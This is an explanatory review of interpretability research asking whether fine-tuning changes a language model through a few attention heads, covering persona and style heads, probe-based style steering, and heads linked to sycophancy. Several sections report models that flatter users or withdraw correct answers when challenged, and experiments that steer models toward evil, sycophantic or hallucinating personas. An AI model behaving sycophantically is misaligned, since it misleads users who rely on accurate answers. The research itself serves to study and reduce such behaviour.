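# Does fine-tuning act on a few attention heads? The evidence on style, helpfulness and training method

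## What the question asks and how a model's parts are examined

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Before fine-tuning, the model (the base model) has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists typical failures of base models, which may repeat a question, make up further questions or add context instead of answering. After fine-tuning, the same network answers the question in a recognisable style, with polite openings, numbered lists and closing reminders. Finding where in the network this change occurs is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its parts work.

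One proposed answer is that fine-tuning acts on a few attention heads, small units that the next paragraphs describe. This answer claims both that a few components account for the change and that they are the same components whichever training method the developer used. Either claim could be true without the other, since each method might act on its own small set of heads, or all methods might act on the same several hundred.

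### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the "residual stream". It is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (a feed-forward block made of neurons), and both read from the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

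An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one using four weight matrices. The query matrix produces a vector at the current position i, and the key matrix produces one at each position j that the head can draw on. The attention weight A(i,j) measures how well the query and key match, normalised so that the weights sum to one. The value matrix W_V turns the residual stream x(j) at each source position into a vector v(j) = W_V x(j), and the head takes the weighted sum r(i) = Σ A(i,j) v(j). The output matrix W_O converts r(i) into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies, and training can change one without the other. The MLP processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer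 typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can delete or swap one head's output without changing the other heads in that layer. This makes heads convenient to study, but it is less clear that they are the right units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a single head can serve several unrelated functions and that some representations may span several layers. Counting "important heads" therefore divides up the network in a way that may not match how it works.

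The search space is also large. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 784. There are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten heads out of 1,024, so nobody tests every set. Researchers usually score heads one at a time and combine the highest-scoring ones, which can miss heads that matter only in combination. The resulting claims can be very narrow, such as the one about three style heads discussed in the next section.

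### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation trains it on judgements of which answer is better. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model (a second network trained on human judgements) or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Developers often apply several of these methods in sequence.

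Any of them can update all the weights ("full" fine-tuning) or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix alongside them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that such additions amount to less than 1% of a model's parameters. Despite its size, a low-rank addition to a layer's query matrix will normally change every head in that layer, because the matrix stacks the query weights of all the heads.

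### Four things that "this head matters" can mean

Suppose someone reports that a certain head matters for politeness. The report could mean any of the following:

- A classifier can read from the head's output whether the reply will be polite.
- The head causes politeness, in that the behaviour weakens when the head's output is gone.
- Fine-tuning moved the head's weights.
- The head carries the difference between the base model and the tuned one, so that transplanting its tuned output into the base model makes the base model more polite.

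Each meaning has its own test. To test readability, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a component's activations. To test causation, they intervene while the model runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts these interventions by what replaces the original activation. Ablation replaces it with zero or an average value, while activation patching replaces it with an activation from a run on a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, one prompt asks for the capital of Italy and another asks for the capital of France. A researcher inserts activations from the first run into the second and observes whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. To find moved weights, researchers subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's, without running either. To test the last meaning, they use cross-model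 patching, in which they give both models the same input and insert a component's output from one model into the other.

Different tests can pick out different heads, as an invented example shows. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to begin its replies with thanks when the user asks a question, but not when the user gives a command. Head A registers whether the message is a question. A probe on its output predicts the thanks perfectly, but no later component uses that output, and ablating the head changes nothing. Head B copies forward a signal that marks the start of a reply. Ablating it removes the thanks, but the head did the same job before fine-tuning, and a probe on its output cannot predict the thanks because the signal is identical for questions and commands. Head C has the largest weight change in the model, but this is because the training data happened to include a lot of computer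 code, and the head is inactive in ordinary conversation. Head D's weights have not changed, but an MLP a few layers earlier has, and head D now copies forward a "give thanks" signal that the base model never produced. Patching head D's output into the base model makes that model give thanks too. Researchers using probing, ablation, weight comparison and patching could therefore each name a different head and be right by their own test, although the training change that produced the thanks is in the MLP.

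Studies of real models have found several of these gaps between the information a probe can detect and the information a model uses. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including statements with negations. The probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models did not use the information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. Because a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information, Sharkey and colleagues treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about causes, which an intervention then has to confirm.

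Causal evidence also needs care, because ablation can show that a head is necessary without showing what it contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablated heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt reversed 82% of the drop. By the usual standards, this head looks like part of a mechanism for time arithmetic. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control transplant from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head therefore carried general context from the prompt,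 not a specific instruction to add. An ablation result on a "politeness head" leaves the same doubt.

The gap between a head's activity and its weights is the subject of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*. A head may look decisive because it gathers and amplifies signals that other components produce, as head D does. Their remedy is to copy a component's weights, instead of its output, from the tuned model into the base model. They score the result as

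effect = [F(base with the tuned component) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)],

where F measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with following instructions. A score of 1 means that the component alone closes the whole gap between the models, and 0 means that it closes none of it. The same formula works for transplanted outputs, so one can compare the two scores for a single head. When Sun and colleagues did this for instruction following, the components whose weights held the change tended to lie in shallow layers, and heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the result.

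### Why researchers expected a small change

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only about 1,000 examples and obtained a capable assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the training that makes it an assistant) teaches it which format to use when talking to users.

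Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence in the models' next-token predictions. They gave a query to an aligned model and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable token. At each position in that answer, they gave the base model the same query and preceding tokens, and checked how it ranked the aligned model's token. A position counted as unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. Over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. For three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two tuned by SFT and one with RL from human feedback, the paper gives a slightly lower shifted share of 5% to 7%. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic ("However", "Here", "Thank") or belonged to refusals and safety warnings, while words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted.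 The shift was strongest at the start of a reply and weakened as the reply went on.

These figures describe models from 2023, and the design makes the base model look somewhat closer to the aligned model than it is, because at every step it continues text that the aligned model has already steered. On its own, the base model would diverge at the first shifted token. Later work suggests that those few tokens strongly influence the rest of the answer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2026 paper, a 70-billion-parameter base model wrote most of each answer, and a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word wherever the base model was unsure. That was enough to bring the output close to the narrow, predictable range typical of aligned models.

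The pattern also depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by RL on mathematics. More than 83% of token positions kept almost the same next-token distribution under one RL recipe, and more than 98% did under another. SFT on the same base model shifted the distribution at many more positions. Inserting fewer than 4% of tokens from the more conservative RL model into the base model's solutions raised accuracy on a competition test from about 8% to about 25%, matching the RL model. The 83% and 98% figures are based on the divergence between whole distributions, so they are not comparable with Lin and colleagues' ranks.

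Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial in this sense. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model and retrained only the final output matrix to reproduce the aligned model's predictions. This recovered all of the aligned model's gains on tests of safety and toxicity, on average 78% of its gain on a test of truthfulness, and 58% of its gain on school mathematics. In one example, the retrained model set out a shopping bill in the same tidy steps as the aligned model but added it up wrongly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this measure because they see no reason to define "superficial" as what can be achieved by retraining the last matrix. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the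 model. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, was enough to bring the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics.

None of this shows that few components change. Chen and colleagues reproduced much of the aligned style without modifying any attention heads, so a shift in style need not be located in heads, though ordinary fine-tuning may still put it there. The short programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information a change requires, not where in the model it occurs. A prompt of a few hundred bits changes no weights but can alter the activity of every head. And because components add their outputs into one sum, either a few or many of them could produce the same change. If "Thank" scores two points below "The" in the base model, one head that adds three points to "Thank" will reverse the order, and so will a thousand heads that add 0.003 each. A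 mild change in output can also arise early in the network. Laubrock also studied how well models judge whether a text is by a human or an AI, and in two models with saved checkpoints from each training stage, the weights behind the change in those judgements were in the early layers.

### How much overlap chance alone produces

The claim that every method alters the same heads calls for comparing lists of heads, and such lists share some members by accident. Take two random sets of k₁ and k₂ heads from a model with N heads. Each head in the second set has a probability of k₁/N of also being in the first, so the expected number of shared heads is

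k₁ × k₂ / N.

For two sets of ten out of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, this gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Two such sets will share one head by chance in roughly one comparison out of 11, and two or more in fewer than one out of 200. But two random sets that each contain 30% of the heads will share about 30% of their members, so an overlap of that size is not evidence that the sets are related.

The formula assumes that every head is equally likely to be selected, which is rarely true. If both selection methods favour the same eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective N is 256 and the expected overlap between two sets of ten heads rises to about 0.4. Two models tuned from the same base model may also share the heads that cause a behaviour because both kept what pretraining built, even if the two training methods changed quite different weights. A study has to examine the base model as well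 to distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

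## Attention heads that carry style and persona

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), a study of better ways to control chatbots, makes the narrowest claim about style. It reports that three attention heads in a single layer govern the persona and style of a model's replies. The study found three such heads, which it named "Style Modulation Heads", in each of two models. They make up about 0.4% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models had already been fine-tuned before the study began.

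Izawa and colleagues wanted to fix a problem with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. The direction is usually added to the residual stream, but strong steering there makes the text incoherent. In one example, Qwen explained household recycling in the role of a humorous assistant. Its answer scored 78 out of 100 for coherency without steering, 46 at strength 1 and 0.3 at strength 2.5, where it mostly repeated the word "like". They suspected that the residual stream mixes the persona with too much unrelated information, so they looked for the components that write the persona into the stream.

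### Turning a persona into a direction

Three of the study's six personas relate to safety: evil, sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and hallucination (inventing facts). The others are humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects to fail. For each persona, the researchers used five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. In the humorous pairs, one prompt begins "You are a Humorous assistant" and calls for jokes, while the other begins "You are a helpful assistant" and calls for plain, serious answers. The model answered twenty questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 replies per persona, half in character and half neutral.

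At any chosen point in the network, the researchers average the activation over all the tokens of a reply. The persona vector is then a difference in means:

f(h) = (mean of h over in-character replies) − (mean of h over neutral replies).

To steer, they add α·f(h) to the activation at that point, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the persona.

They computed persona vectors at the input and output of every attention block and every MLP, and compared them across layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen, the persona vector in the residual stream turns gradually through the early layers, changes direction sharply when the attention block of layer 20 adds its output, and then keeps that direction to the end of the network. The same sharp change happens at layer 14 in Llama. This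 suggests that the attention blocks at these layers produce the persona direction.

Such a break could also be a general feature of how the network processes text, so the researchers made the same comparison with activations from ordinary replies to 1,000 questions. Llama showed no sharp change at layer 14. Qwen showed a weaker version of the persona pattern, so its break is less clearly specific to persona.

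Next they steered the output of each attention block and each MLP separately, using the neutral prompts and a fixed strength of 2.5. The persona became much stronger only when they steered the attention block at the break, except for hallucination in Qwen, where steering worked best at layer 19. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

### Scoring each head

Since head outputs add up, the persona vector of an attention block is a sum with one term per head. Write uᵢ for head i's term, which is the head's own persona vector after the output matrix W_O has converted it into residual-stream form, and v for the persona vector of the whole block. The head contribution score is the dot product

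sᵢ = uᵢ · v.

Because the terms add up to v, the scores add up to v · v, the squared length of the block's persona vector. Each score is therefore a share of that total, although some can be negative.

An invented example with four heads and a residual stream of only two dimensions shows how this works:

| Head | Term uᵢ | Score uᵢ · v |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 20 |
| B | (2, 2) | 10 |
| C | (0, −3) | 0 |
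| D | (−1, 0) | −5 |
| Whole block | v = (5, 0) | 25 |

Head A supplies 80% of the total and head B 40%, while head D's share is negative. Head C's term is longer than head B's but scores zero because it is perpendicular to v. That zero is a little misleading, since head C cancels the perpendicular part of A's and B's combined terms, and v would point in a different direction without it.

Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen had the highest scores for all six personas, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. A dot product gives higher scores to heads with large outputs, so the researchers repeated the ranking with cosine similarity, which does not depend on the size of the output, and found the same heads. For hallucination in Qwen, they later steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 instead, so the three heads in layer 20 do not cover every persona even in that model.

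The paper numbers heads inconsistently, which makes them harder to locate in the models. It lists a head 28 in Qwen, which has 28 heads per layer, and a head 32 in Llama, which has 32. Those heads exist only if the count starts at one, but the paper also lists a head 0 in Llama, which exists only if the count starts at zero. Most software counts from zero, so the three Qwen heads would probably be numbered 2, 4 and 27 there.

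Some of these heads also share weights. Both models use grouped-query attention, in which several neighbouring heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Each group contains seven heads in Qwen and four in Llama. Heads 3 and 5 in Qwen therefore share a value matrix, as do heads 30 and 32 in Llama, and fine-tuning cannot change that matrix for one head without changing it for the other.

### Steering the three heads and removing them

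The researchers measured the effect of steering by having GPT-4.1-mini score each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherency. Three human judges agreed with its ranking of paired replies more than 90% of the time, but each pair matched a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one, which made the ranking fairly easy.

They then compared the three heads with other places to steer, including the residual stream just after the attention block and just after the MLP. Stronger steering raises the trait score but lowers coherency, so a fair comparison has to require a minimum level of coherency. For each place, the researchers averaged the trait scores it could reach at coherency levels from 80 upwards. They report an upper and a lower version of this average. The table gives the lower one for steering towards each persona under neutral prompts.

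| Persona | Qwen: stream after MLP | Qwen: stream after attention | Qwen: three heads | Llama: stream after MLP | Llama: stream after attention | Llama: three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Sycophancy | 9.6 | 19.9 | 31.5 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 23.0 |
| Hallucination | 26.0 | 42.8 | 59.8 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| Humorous | 10.7 | 12.4 | 40.8 | 5.5 | 20.1 | 47.1 |
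| Loser | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| Passionate | 90.0 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 93.1 |

Steering the heads has a large advantage over steering other locations for humour, and a modest one or none for the other traits. Steering works at every location for the passionate persona, so that result is little evidence about which location matters. No location produces much evil while the text stays coherent, so "govern" is a strong word for the heads' effect on that trait. On the upper version of the score, counting steering in both directions, the heads ranked first in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. In Llama, steering the residual stream after attention worked better than steering the heads for increasing the three safety-related traits.

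Steering away from a persona that the system prompt had requested gave clearer results. For humour in Qwen, the lower score was 100 with the three heads and 73.3 with the residual stream after the MLP, where 100 means full suppression. For hallucination in Llama, the figures were 89.2 and 13.7. The researchers also tried adding heads whose terms point against v, like head D in the example, in case they helped keep the text coherent. This usually gave worse results. In Llama, adding two such heads cut the suppression of the evil persona from 99.8 to 9.4.

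Ablation tests whether the model can stay in character without the heads. With the in-character prompts in place, the researchers set the high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero at every token, starting with layer 20, then adding layer 15 and then layer 19. Trait scores fell sharply. They did not fall when the researchers removed random heads, and they barely fell when the researchers removed high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18 instead. Coherency and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, held steady. Scores on IFEval, a test of obedience to explicit instructions, also held steady while only heads in layers 20 and 15 were removed. A similar sequence of ablations in Llama gave similar results.

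This is the best evidence in the paper that the models rely on these heads, but it concerns more than three of them. The researchers chose layers 15 and 19 because steering there had also increased the traits, which fits poorly with the claim that a single layer is responsible. The lay summary in *Steering at the Source* makes an even stronger claim, describing "just three specialized" heads that independently form personality and speaking style.

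It is also unclear whether the heads control style in general or only pass on role-play instructions. Every in-character prompt names a character, and every neutral prompt asks for "a helpful assistant". A head that only copied the requested character from the system prompt into the reply would score highly for all six personas, and removing it would make the model drop the character. The stable IFEval scores are evidence against a general failure to follow instructions, but not against a failure to follow role-play instructions in particular.

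The researchers also did not measure the default assistant manner that fine-tuning typically adds. Their trait scores measure departures from that default. When they removed the heads, the model lost the character but still wrote coherently, so the default manner may not depend on these heads at all.

Results were less clear-cut in larger models. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, steering worked at about six attention layers between layers 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer varied with the trait. Some heads in both models still scored highly across personas, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B the scores did not fully predict which heads would work well for steering. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread a function over more layers, and that architecture may also matter. Four models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

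### Style heads chosen by probing

Other researchers select heads by how well a probe can read style from them. *Dressing Up LLM* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in DRESS, a method that makes a chatbot answer in the language of Shakespeare's plays or the eighteenth-century Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

Ma and colleagues built pairs of answers with the same meaning but different styles. GPT-4 rewrote lines from the plays and the novel in everyday modern language, and rewrote ordinary chatbot answers in the literary styles. This gave about 4,000 pairs for each style. The researchers fed each question and answer to Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and recorded every head's activation at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell the literary version from the plain one and tested it on a held-out fifth of the data. Because the two answers in a pair mean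 the same thing, a successful probe should be detecting style.

DRESS edits the 64 heads with the most accurate probes, which is 4% of the model's 1,600. Within each head, it keeps the 16 directions that account for most of the variation in the differences between paired activations. As the model generates text, DRESS shifts the activations along those directions by an amount that depends on how far the current activation is from the target style.

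Ma and colleagues multiply three scores: how often a classifier recognises the style, how closely the meaning matches the unedited answer, and how fluent the text is. For Shakespeare, DRESS scored 28.9%, a relative gain of 7.84% over the best alternative, which scored 26.8%. For the Chinese novel, it scored 29.1%, a relative gain of 23.8% over the best alternative, LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples, which scored 23.5%. The gains in GPT-4's overall ratings were smaller, at 1.37% for Shakespeare and 4.19% for the novel. An edit to 64 heads can therefore match a small fine-tuning run on the combined score, but that does not mean the fine-tuning worked through those heads.

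The comparison also leaves open whether these were the right heads. An older method, inference-time intervention, also picks its heads by probe accuracy, and Ma and colleagues used 64 heads for it too. It scored 21.8% for the Chinese novel, compared with 29.1% for DRESS, so the improvement must come mainly from how DRESS edits the heads. The paper reports no test with 64 random heads.

Using probes, the researchers could detect style in every layer. No layer stood out, though within each layer style was much easier to detect from some heads than from others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Izawa and colleagues of a single layer, because the two studies measured different things. The probes used activations from finished answers that the researchers had supplied. An answer full of "thou" and "doth" is easy to recognise as Shakespearean from the first layer onwards, and once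 that information is in the residual stream, any later head can read it. Such a head might play no part in choosing the style of the model's own text.

### When style heads are also truth heads

Editing style heads can make a model's answers less truthful. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that models edited to sound Shakespearean gave more false answers. For example, when one edited model was asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, its answer listed the parrot, the magpie and the canary as having some skill at arithmetic.

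Shen and colleagues used the same Qwen chat model as DRESS and trained one set of probes to detect style and another to separate true from false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The truth probes were most accurate in the middle layers, while style was again readable in all layers. Both sets of probes picked out some of the same heads. In these shared heads, the average difference between stylised and plain answers was more closely aligned with the average difference between true and false answers than in other heads. Steering a shared head towards Shakespearean style therefore also moves its activation along the direction that separates true from false answers.

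For this finding, the paper reports t = 2.7052 with p = 0.0011, but a t of that size cannot give a two-sided p much below 0.007. The correct p may be 0.011, which would still support the claim. The paper also does not state how many heads it edited or how many were on both lists. If each list had 64 heads, as in DRESS, we would expect about 2.6 shared heads by chance (64 × 64 / 1,600). Without the actual numbers, we cannot tell whether style and truth share more heads than two unrelated properties would.

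The proposed remedy, StyliTruth, makes the two sets of directions perpendicular in the shared heads. It multiplies the truth differences by I − VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the main style directions, which removes everything that lies along those directions. It then extracts the truth directions from what is left and steers style and truth separately. On a score that combines the two, StyliTruth beat the best alternative by 30.65% for the Chinese novel and 10.83% for Shakespeare.

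These percentages seem to come from a test of only 72 questions, since every truthfulness figure in the main comparison of methods is a multiple of 1/72. If so, StyliTruth gave 36 answers in the style of the Chinese novel that were both true and informative, compared with 22 for DRESS. For Shakespeare, the counts were 28 and 24. When Shen and colleagues left out the step that separates the directions, the count for the Chinese novel fell from 36 to 23, which is the best sign that interference in the shared heads is real. The results include no score for the unedited model, so the total loss of truthfulness is unknown.

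The overlap weakens the case for dedicated style heads, at least for heads that researchers pick by probing. Izawa and colleagues saw no loss of knowledge when they removed the heads they studied, but they tested knowledge with MMLU, which is multiple-choice. A model can keep its score on such questions while becoming more likely to repeat misconceptions in free text.

### Why a successful push is weak evidence of location

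Steering a head involves very little of the head itself, so it is not the causal test it appears to be. In the invented layer above, steering head A at strength 7.5 adds 7.5 × (4, 1) = (30, 7.5) to the residual stream. The effect would be exactly the same if the researcher left head A alone and added (30, 7.5) directly to the stream after the attention block, because the head's attention pattern and weights play no role in this addition. By steering three heads, Izawa and colleagues showed that the sum of those heads' persona vectors is a cleaner direction to add than the persona vector of the whole residual stream. That is useful for controlling a model, but it does not establish that the model normally uses those heads to set its style.

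The same arithmetic explains another of their results, that heads with higher contribution scores tend to produce larger increases in the trait. At a fixed strength, the push along v is proportional to the contribution score: 30 for head A, 15 for head B, 0 for head C and −7.5 for head D. If v expresses the persona at all, steering higher-scoring heads should increase the trait more, whether or not the model depends on those heads.

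*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested whether steering a behaviour by editing a head shows that the behaviour is located in that head, using truthfulness as the test case. The researchers drew 24 single heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each. Five of the 24 steered the model about as well as the established method, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If a similar share held in a model with 1,024 heads, about 200 heads could each be mistaken for "the truthfulness head", although an estimate from 24 heads is very uncertain. The researchers conclude that even when editing a single head has a nearly optimal effect, this does not show that the behaviour is located there.

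This result counts more heavily against DRESS and StyliTruth than against the work on persona. In almost any head, an optimised edit can find a direction that later layers will respond to, whereas Izawa and colleagues added only what each head already produced. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of where models store facts, points out that a successful edit does not prove that stronger localisation makes edits more successful, that the component is necessary for the behaviour, or that it is the best place to edit. Izawa and colleagues' ablations address whether the persona heads are necessary, and their comparison of several sites partly addresses whether those heads are the best place to edit. Nobody has run an optimised search over random single heads for persona, so other heads might work just as well.

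None of the three studies shows whether fine-tuning created these heads. Izawa and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models and no base model. They suggest that developers could fine-tune only specialised components like these, but they did not try this. Both Ma and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used a chat model in their main experiments. Ma and colleagues repeated theirs on a model they call only LLaMA-3-8B, which could be the base or the chat version, but they did not compare heads before and after training.

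Literary style more likely comes from pretraining. Shakespeare's plays are common in pretraining data, and a base model can continue a Shakespearean scene without any fine-tuning. LLaMA-3-8B failed to imitate the Chinese novel from examples in its prompt, and Ma and colleagues thought this was probably because its pretraining data contained too little text of that kind.

A researcher could test the persona heads directly and fairly easily by feeding the same system prompts and finished replies to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and computing the head contribution scores there. If heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 already had the highest scores, the fine-tuned model would have inherited them. If not, the next step would be to check whether fine-tuning had changed the heads' own weights or only the signals they receive from earlier layers.

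## Attention heads behind agreement, refusal and helpfulness

Helpfulness is harder to measure than style because it combines several behaviours. A helpful assistant follows instructions, keeps its answers consistent, declines dangerous requests and tells users when they are wrong, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Agreement is hard to judge because users may like a model that always takes their side even though its advice is worthless. Researchers therefore look for the heads behind one part of helpfulness at a time, such as instruction following, agreement, refusal or consistency, and none of the studies below isolates a head for helpfulness as a whole. For instruction following, weight-patching experiments by Sun and colleagues pointed to middle-layer heads that route the results of changes made earlier in the network.

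### Withdrawing a correct answer

Izawa and colleagues treated sycophancy as a character assigned in the system prompt. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy that appears without such an instruction. The model answers a factual question correctly, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. The paper tests Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on questions from TruthfulQA. Both models give apologetic replies typical of instruction-tuned versions.

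Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave way from those in which it did not. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate and the best on an MLP was 97.3%. Probes were accurate on only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. Because probes outside the heads were also accurate, the evidence for heads in particular comes from steering. The researchers pushed activations in the residual stream, MLPs and heads away from the sycophantic direction and counted how many correct answers the model still withdrew.

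| Intervention | Gemma: correct answers withdrawn | Llama: correct answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Gemma withdrew 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is well beyond chance, although steering along a random direction in the heads achieved about a third of that reduction. The researchers also searched more thoroughly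 when steering the heads, varying the number of heads and the steering strength together, whereas at the other sites they mostly steered one layer at a time.

With steering, Gemma's correct second answers rose from 70 to 88. By subtraction, ten of the extra 18 came from questions it had first answered wrongly. This supports the method, because steering that only made the model keep its first answers would not have produced those corrections. The benefit was smaller on questions from other tests. In Llama, steering lowered the withdrawal rate on MMLU from 63.9% to 58.8%, and the system prompt alone lowered it to 58.3%.

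Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole dialogue. They suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection. However, adding a direction to a head's output does not change what that head attends to, so steering could reduce this attention only indirectly, through later layers or later tokens.

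About ten of those 32 sycophancy heads were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. Two random lists of 32 would share about four of Gemma-3-4B's 272 heads. But if both lists came mostly from the same dozen middle layers, which contain 96 heads, chance alone would produce an overlap of about ten. The steering results are better evidence that the two properties are distinct, because pushing along the truthfulness direction made Gemma's answers more accurate but did not change how often it withdrew them.

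### Three kinds of agreement, one set of heads

People agree for different reasons, and a model's agreement might also have several internal sources. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They wrote system prompts for three agreeable characters. One is warm and wants harmony, one flatters people to win their approval, and one gives way for fear of conflict. The model responded as each character, and as a neutral one, to 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment.

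The replies were hard to tell apart. When GPT-4o-mini was asked which of five prompts had produced each reply (the fifth was a prompt against sycophancy), it was right 57.8% of the time. Probes on the model's activations separated the characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The probes could have been detecting the wording of the system prompts, so Jain and colleagues also tested situations that called for each kind of agreement, without a character prompt. Probe accuracy at layer 18 was then 96.7%.

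Jain and colleagues ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed for a warm, a flattering and a fearful character. The most influential heads mattered for all three. Another 26 heads were selective for the warm character, meaning that ablating them changed its output more than 1.5 times as much as the average for the other two. No head was selective for the flattering or the fearful character.

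Single-head scores could not predict the effect of ablating heads together. Ablating two of the warm character's heads in layer 22 together caused 1.74 times as much disruption as the sum of their separate effects. For another pair in the same layer, the joint effect was only about a quarter of the sum, which suggests that each head can compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating all six of the heads that the researchers ranked as most important caused about as much disruption as ablating just one of them did on average. Adding up their single-head scores would have overstated their combined effect more than fivefold.

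For the warm character, ablating the top ten heads together produced 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output. For the other two characters, it produced 1.6% and 1.7%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the computation is widely distributed. But removing a layer's output damages everything the layer does, including grammar and topic, so ten heads could account for much of the agreeable behaviour and still produce only a few per cent of that effect.

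The two sycophancy studies have compatible results, although Genadi and colleagues found a sparse set of heads and Jain and colleagues found a distributed process in which even specialised heads matter little. A small group of heads can serve several kinds of agreement, and Genadi and colleagues could not have detected this because they studied only one kind. The interventions also differ. Steering adds a signal, which can work even if the model normally uses many other routes, while ablation removes one route and leaves the others to compensate. The behaviours are also only loosely related, since abandoning a fact under questioning differs from playing an anxious character on request.

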